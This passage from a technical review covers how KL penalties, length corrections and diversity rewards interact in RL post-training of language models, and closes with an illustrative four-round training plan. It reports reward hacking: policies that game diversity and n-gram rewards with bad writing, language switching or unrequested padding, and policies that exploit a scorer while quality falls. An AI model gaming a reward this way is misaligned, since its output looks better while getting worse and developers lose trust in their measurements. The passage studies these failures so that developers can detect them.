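When the reward includes a diversity measure, the policy can learn to raise the score without becoming more varied in any useful way. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared two rewards on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One was higher when ten stories written from the same prompt were farther apart in embedding space. The other, part of a method called DivLM, used a language model to label each story's genre, tone, style and named entities, and was higher when the labels were more evenly spread. Both runs started from a version of the model further trained on fiction. In the table, higher scores for genre, tone and style mean that a group of stories is more evenly spread over the categories.

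| Measure | Original model | After fiction training | Embedding reward | Category reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.125 | 0.174 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Genre | 0.293 | 0.413 | 0.546 | 0.606 |
| Tone | 0.345 | 0.532 | 0.360 | 0.667 |
| Style | 0.291 | 0.546 | 0.237 | 0.644 |

The embedding reward increased distance as intended, but it undid most of the variety in tone and all of the variety in style that the fiction training had added, leaving style less varied than in the original model. The category reward did well on its own categories and produced almost as much embedding distance as the embedding reward, even though distance was not part of its reward.

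Bad writing can also raise embedding distance. A variant of DPO that Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested had the highest distance of all, 0.236, but finished fewer than 2% of its stories. Human readers gave its stories an average of 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for diversity, compared with 4.0 and 3.9 for DivLM. To prevent this, DivLM rewards diversity only when a story passes at least two of three quality checks. It also caps the effect of named entities, so that a model cannot raise its reward by filling its stories with names, and includes a length penalty because training otherwise led to shorter stories.

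N-gram rewards fail in a similar way. In the DARLING experiments on mathematics, the policy switched languages to raise its n-gram score, and its single-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, below the 23.4% of ordinary GRPO. On chat prompts, the n-gram version won about as many comparisons as DARLING but gave 3.59 different answers per prompt, compared with 5.49 for DARLING.

Even a classifier trained on meaning can encourage padding. In one NoveltyBench prompt, the user asks for a single place to buy a wallet, with no explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter model replied "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops in four answers, but it added several lines of unwanted reasons to each. Two answers recommended the same shop for different reasons. If a classifier labels such a pair as different, the model can easily earn the reward by writing longer explanations,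 so developers should track length whenever they add a diversity term.

### Whether a diversity term beats a larger β

Any diversity term should have to beat the simpler option of increasing the KL coefficient. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this on the keyword task by training DPO with several values of $\beta$ and varying the sampling temperature. At any given quality score, DivPO was at least as diverse as every alternative. This is good evidence for choosing examples that are both rare and good, though only for lists of five words.

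MARA's result on the 1-or-2 task is similar, since ordinary training collapsed at nearly every coefficient tried. Averaged over three ModeBench domains, replay had higher pass@8 than a KL penalty that kept the same diversity. But the penalty did better in the Python and meal-planning domains, where the starting model already gave many different correct answers. A developer whose starting model is varied and reasonably accurate may therefore need only a larger $\beta$.

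Sun and colleagues compare each method, CD-RLHF and the 2024 test-generation method, with one ordinary RLHF result per model and task. These comparisons show that a bonus can add diversity to a given setup, but a larger KL coefficient $\beta$ might have done the same.

A diversity term can also reduce the need for a strong KL penalty. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tried KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the settings that scored best on quality and diversity together used 0.001. But a diversity term still depends on a varied starting point. Without the extra training on fiction, the same category reward raised the average diversity score only from 0.378 to 0.447, compared with 0.705 for the full method.

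Few of these experiments resemble training over many long rounds. The ModeBench runs lasted 3,072 updates and the outcome-based runs 700, but both used a fixed automatic check throughout. EVOL-RL comes closest to a feedback loop, because its labels change with the policy. None of the main comparisons refits a reward model between rounds or resets the reference model.

In theory, MARA's target should stay even across good answers however often the developer resets the reference, because its formula cancels differences in the probabilities that the reference gives those answers. This holds only for answers that the policy still samples. Replay avoids this limit because a stored example remains available after the policy has stopped producing it.

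## Using the three together and recognising a failing run

A KL penalty, a length correction and a diversity term all act on the same policy, so changing one can alter the effect of the others. Some of these interactions can be derived from the formulas, and there is experimental evidence about others.

### How the three measures affect one another

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so if the policy has drifted equally far from the reference at every token, a longer answer gets a larger penalty. Suppose the drift is 0.002 nats per token and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1 for a 500-token answer and 0.3 for a 1,500-token answer, the same as deducting 0.0002 per token for length. The penalty is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical, and grows as they diverge.

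The KL penalty is still not a substitute for a length penalty, because it pulls answers towards the reference model's typical length rather than towards brevity. At the optimum, two equally rewarded answers keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, whatever their lengths. In the DPO experiments by Park, Ermon and colleagues, smaller values of $\beta$ led to longer answers, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ partway through a run should expect to retune the length correction.

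Averaging over tokens changes the effect of a given $\beta$, as it does in length-normalised DPO. If the developer subtracts the average KL per token from the reward instead of the sum, the penalty becomes half as strong when answers grow from 500 to 1,000 tokens, even if no settings change.

GRPO's usual loss avoids this because it divides both the reward term and the KL term by the length of the response. Changing only one divisor changes the relative weight of the two terms. If only the reward term switches to a constant divisor of 2,000 tokens, the penalty becomes four times as strong relative to the reward in a 500-token response, but only 1.3 times as strong in a 1,500-token one. These effects of averaging follow from the formulas.

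A diversity term works against the KL penalty when the reference is narrow. Suppose the reference prefers one correct answer to another by 15 to 1, and the developer adds a bonus of 0.1 times the chance that two samples differ. The best policy then splits 81/19 between the answers with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, and 56/44 with $\beta = 0.01$. If the reference were already evenly split, both terms would favour an even split. These results also follow from the formulas, and they fit the story-writing experiments by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, where the smallest of three KL coefficients worked best alongside a diversity reward. A rising KL divergence can therefore be a sign that the diversity term is working.

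Any correction that changes the spread of the reward scores also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Rankings of responses do not show this change, so *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a uniform change of scale, but versions without that division are still affected.

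### What a length penalty did to other qualities

Correcting one bias can make another worse, because a policy that is no longer rewarded for a superficial feature such as length may shift towards a different feature that the reward model also scores highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* names this effect and tests it with the length-penalty experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

The experiment consisted of twelve GRPO runs, with four random seeds for each penalty setting in the table. The penalties are deductions per 100 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. Every run lasted 600 updates, with four responses per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens.

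| Measure | Starting model | No length penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
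| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |
| All answers changed when challenged | 72% | 67% | 71% | 70% |

Stated confidence is the probability the model gave that its trivia answer was correct, and calibration error is the typical gap between that probability and actual accuracy. The next row gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two rows measure sycophancy when a user questions the model's answer.

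The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17% and lowered trivia accuracy by 15 percentage points. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the extra calibration error came from wrong answers. Sycophancy did not change significantly. The weaker penalty also clearly shortened answers, but its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from variation between seeds. Even for the stronger penalty, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy was wide, from 29% to 52%.

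The proposed explanation is that a length penalty removes hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. However, the experiment did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can damage accuracy, but weaker evidence that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. A KL penalty was active throughout and did not prevent the damage, though the experiment tried only one coefficient.

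A length penalty could also favour sycophancy on some kinds of prompt, even though it did not increase sycophancy in the GRPO runs. A separate analysis covered 14,375 responses from eight models to accounts of personal conflicts in which other readers had blamed the writer. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter on average.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models, using each model to choose the best of 64 responses. One correction fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval prompts, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the reward models went from favouring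 long answers to favouring short ones. On school mathematics problems, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other correction removes the direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. On AlpacaEval, it weakened the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt for all five reward models, and four of them then chose better answers. Length corrections can therefore work, but a correlation pooled across prompts is a poor way to check whether they have worked.

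A theorem in the same paper shows why testing the reward model alone is not enough. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different starting policies. Every score on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the true quality of each response is known. But after training, the correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the bias in a third and overcorrects in the fourth. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough measurements of the trained policy to rule out a shift in the bias.

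A developer should therefore measure several features of the policy's responses before and after every correction, including features the correction is not meant to affect. Length, stated confidence, sycophancy and accuracy on open questions are a sensible minimum, and the judge of quality should be independent of the training reward. If quality falls, the next step is to retry with a fraction of the correction. If quality improves at half strength, the original correction was too large. If no fraction helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.

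The same precautions make sense for diversity terms, since DARLING's diversity reward also led to longer explanations that users had not asked for.

### Two runs that lost entropy

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, documents several attempts to stop entropy collapse in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Without any control on entropy, the model's token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Responses to the same prompt became alike, their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled, although the run did not crash.

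Verma then added an entropy bonus for all tokens. A large bonus made the text incoherent, and with a smaller one the collapse returned. Verma concludes that no constant bonus is stable, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. GRPO's formula supports part of this argument. When all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the reward no longer changes the policy, but the bonus still does. A bonus that is too weak early in training can therefore become too strong once this happens for many prompts.

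The conclusion is still too general, because it rests on a comparison of a few settings on one task. EVOL-RL did much worse on its smaller training set without its entropy bonus, and Verma's own remedies for collapse include a small bonus of 0.001. An entropy bonus is worth trying at a low coefficient if the developer watches for entropy rising as well as falling.

The version that worked best for Verma limits entropy loss at particular tokens. For each token, it multiplies two differences from the batch average, one in probability and one in advantage. It then excludes the 0.02% of tokens with the largest products from the update, because reinforcing tokens that are already likely narrows the policy fastest. Entropy settled at about 0.73, then declined slowly to 0.64 by step 750.

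Stable entropy did not prevent the answers from getting worse later. The headline accuracy of 66.7% on trivia questions was also unreliable. It was measured on about 36 questions, and two later tests on 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, responded to a collapse by going back. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to research questions with web searches and images, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls per question. Their rule compares moving averages of entropy, $\bar{H}$, and of the score for the final answer, $\bar{a}$, at update $u$ with their values $w$ updates earlier. It signals a collapse when

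$$\bar{H}_{u-w} - \bar{H}_u \ge \delta_H \quad \text{and} \quad |\bar{a}_u - \bar{a}_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

for several checks in a row. Here $\delta_H$ is the smallest drop in entropy that counts as sharp, and $\delta_a$ is the largest change in score that counts as flat. Requiring both conditions avoids stopping a run whose entropy is falling because the model is getting better. The score excludes bonuses and penalties for behaviour, which could otherwise hide a plateau.

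After the rule detected a collapse, Tang and colleagues restored the policy and optimiser from step 20. They raised the entropy coefficient to 0.005, cut the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015 and resumed training. Entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and validation scores rose above those of the original continuation.

This is one run with two settings changed at once, so the improvement could have come from either, or from different random samples after the restart. The resumed policy scored 42.3% with 75 rounds of tool calls but 35.7% with 50, so scores from different checkpoints are comparable only if the checkpoints were tested with the same number of rounds. A useful control would restart from the same checkpoint with the original settings and a new random seed.

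### Warning signs and what to change first

Reward often falls only after a run has started to fail. In four other runs on the search task, Verma saw the number of searches per question rise sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Developers should therefore track the policy's behaviour as well as its reward. The table gives a starting point for diagnosis.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | First thing to change |
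|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls while reward stays flat | The policy is repeating a few answers | Return to a checkpoint from before the fall and resume with a lower learning rate |
| All samples for many prompts get the same score | Prompts are too easy or too hard, or the samples are near-identical | Replace those prompts; if the samples are near-identical, treat it as a collapse |
| Length rises faster than quality, mostly in wrong answers | The loss divides by response length | Divide by a constant instead |
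| Length rises faster than quality in all answers | The scorer favours length | Re-estimate the length effect within prompts and subtract it |
| The KL term dominates the update | A few tokens have extreme probability ratios, or the policy has moved far from the reference | Check the largest per-token values and the estimator before resetting the reference |
| Proxy reward rises while an independent quality score falls | The policy is exploiting the scorer | Stop at the earlier checkpoint and refit or replace the scorer |
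| Answers get shorter and accuracy on open questions falls | The length penalty is too strong | Halve it |
| Entropy rises and the text becomes incoherent | The entropy bonus is too strong | Return to an earlier checkpoint and reduce the bonus |
| The rewarded diversity measure rises but an independent one does not | The policy is gaming the measure | Change the measure in the reward |

How often all the samples in a group get the same score depends partly on group size. If the policy is right 90% of the time on a prompt, 43% of groups of eight samples will be all correct, compared with 19% of groups of sixteen. Larger groups help while the samples still vary, but do little once the samples are copies of one another.

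The advice on length differs from that of Verma, who blames losses that weight every token equally and recommends averaging within each response first. Liu, Chen and colleagues showed that this averaging, which GRPO uses, weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Verma's evidence comes from a coding run that changed the averaging and the reward together, so it cannot separate their effects. Plotting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately is a better guide than either general rule.

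A developer also cannot judge the KL term's influence from the printed loss. GRPO's advantages average to zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss is close to zero on the first update of a batch even when its gradient is large. The KL term then appears to dominate the loss even in a healthy run. Comparing the sizes of the reward and KL gradients avoids this mistake.

### A plan for four rounds

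Suppose a developer wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems and explain its solutions. A solution that fails the tests gets a reward of 0. One that passes gets 1, plus up to 0.3 from a judge model for the clarity of the explanation. All settings, thresholds and results in this plan are illustrative.

For the round-zero baseline, the developer samples 16 responses from the model to each of 500 held-out problems. A separate language model that plays no part in training groups the correct solutions by approach. The model to be trained also answers 1,000 trivia questions and states its confidence in each answer. Chance alone can move its measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 questions, compared with 16 points with 36 questions.

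The starting settings are:

- **Reference and policy:** The starting model remains the reference for all four rounds, so that small differences in clarity do not compound in the target. Each round continues from the latest policy.
- **KL penalty:** $\beta$ is 0.1, with the $K_1$ estimate summed over tokens and subtracted from the reward.
- **Loss:** Each group has 16 responses. The loss divides by a constant 2,000 tokens and leaves out the division by the standard deviation.
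- **Length:** The developer estimates how much the judge's score rises with length among correct answers to the same problem, subtracts that amount, and repeats the estimate every round.
- **Diversity:** Training has no diversity term at first, but it stores one correct solution for each approach it finds.
- **Checkpoints:** A round lasts 300 updates, and the developer saves the policy and optimiser every 25.

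After each round, the developer repeats the baseline measurements and applies these conditions:

| Measure | Round zero | Continue | Change one setting | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on programming problems | 40% | At least 3 points above the last round | Within 3 points of the last round | More than 3 points below the last round |
| PCMD | 0.50 | At least 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.45 | Below 0.35 |
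| Median length in tokens | 400 | Up to 500 | Over 500 | Over 700 with no gain in accuracy |
| Trivia accuracy | 55% | At least 52% | 48% to 52% | Below 48% |
| Groups all correct or all wrong | 20% | Under 40% | 40% or more | – |

The PCMD limits are relative to round zero because small losses add up. A 10% fall in every round would take PCMD from 0.50 to 0.33, though no single fall would look alarming. The comparison uses only problems with a PCMD estimate in both rounds.

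Suppose the first round raises accuracy to 52%, with a PCMD of 0.47 and a median length of 430 tokens. The developer continues with the same settings. The second round reaches 59%, but PCMD falls to 0.40, so the developer needs to make one change. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 would cut the target accuracy to about 60% on problems the starting model solved 1% of the time. The developer therefore keeps $\beta$ unchanged and begins replaying the stored solutions with a weight of 0.1.

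Halfway through the third round, entropy drops by half within 50 updates while accuracy stays flat. The latest checkpoint has a PCMD of 0.32, so the developer goes back to the last checkpoint before the drop and runs two continuations of 100 updates each. Both use the same new random seed, but the first keeps the original settings and the second cuts the learning rate by a quarter. If both recover, the collapse was probably due to chance. In this example only the second recovers, so the developer keeps the lower learning rate and finishes the round with 63% accuracy, a PCMD of 0.46 and a median length of 480 tokens.

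The fourth round brings accuracy to 64% and median length to 560 tokens, with PCMD unchanged. The one-point change in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, and the new length estimate shows that the judge favours long explanations more strongly than before. The developer therefore releases the model from the third round.
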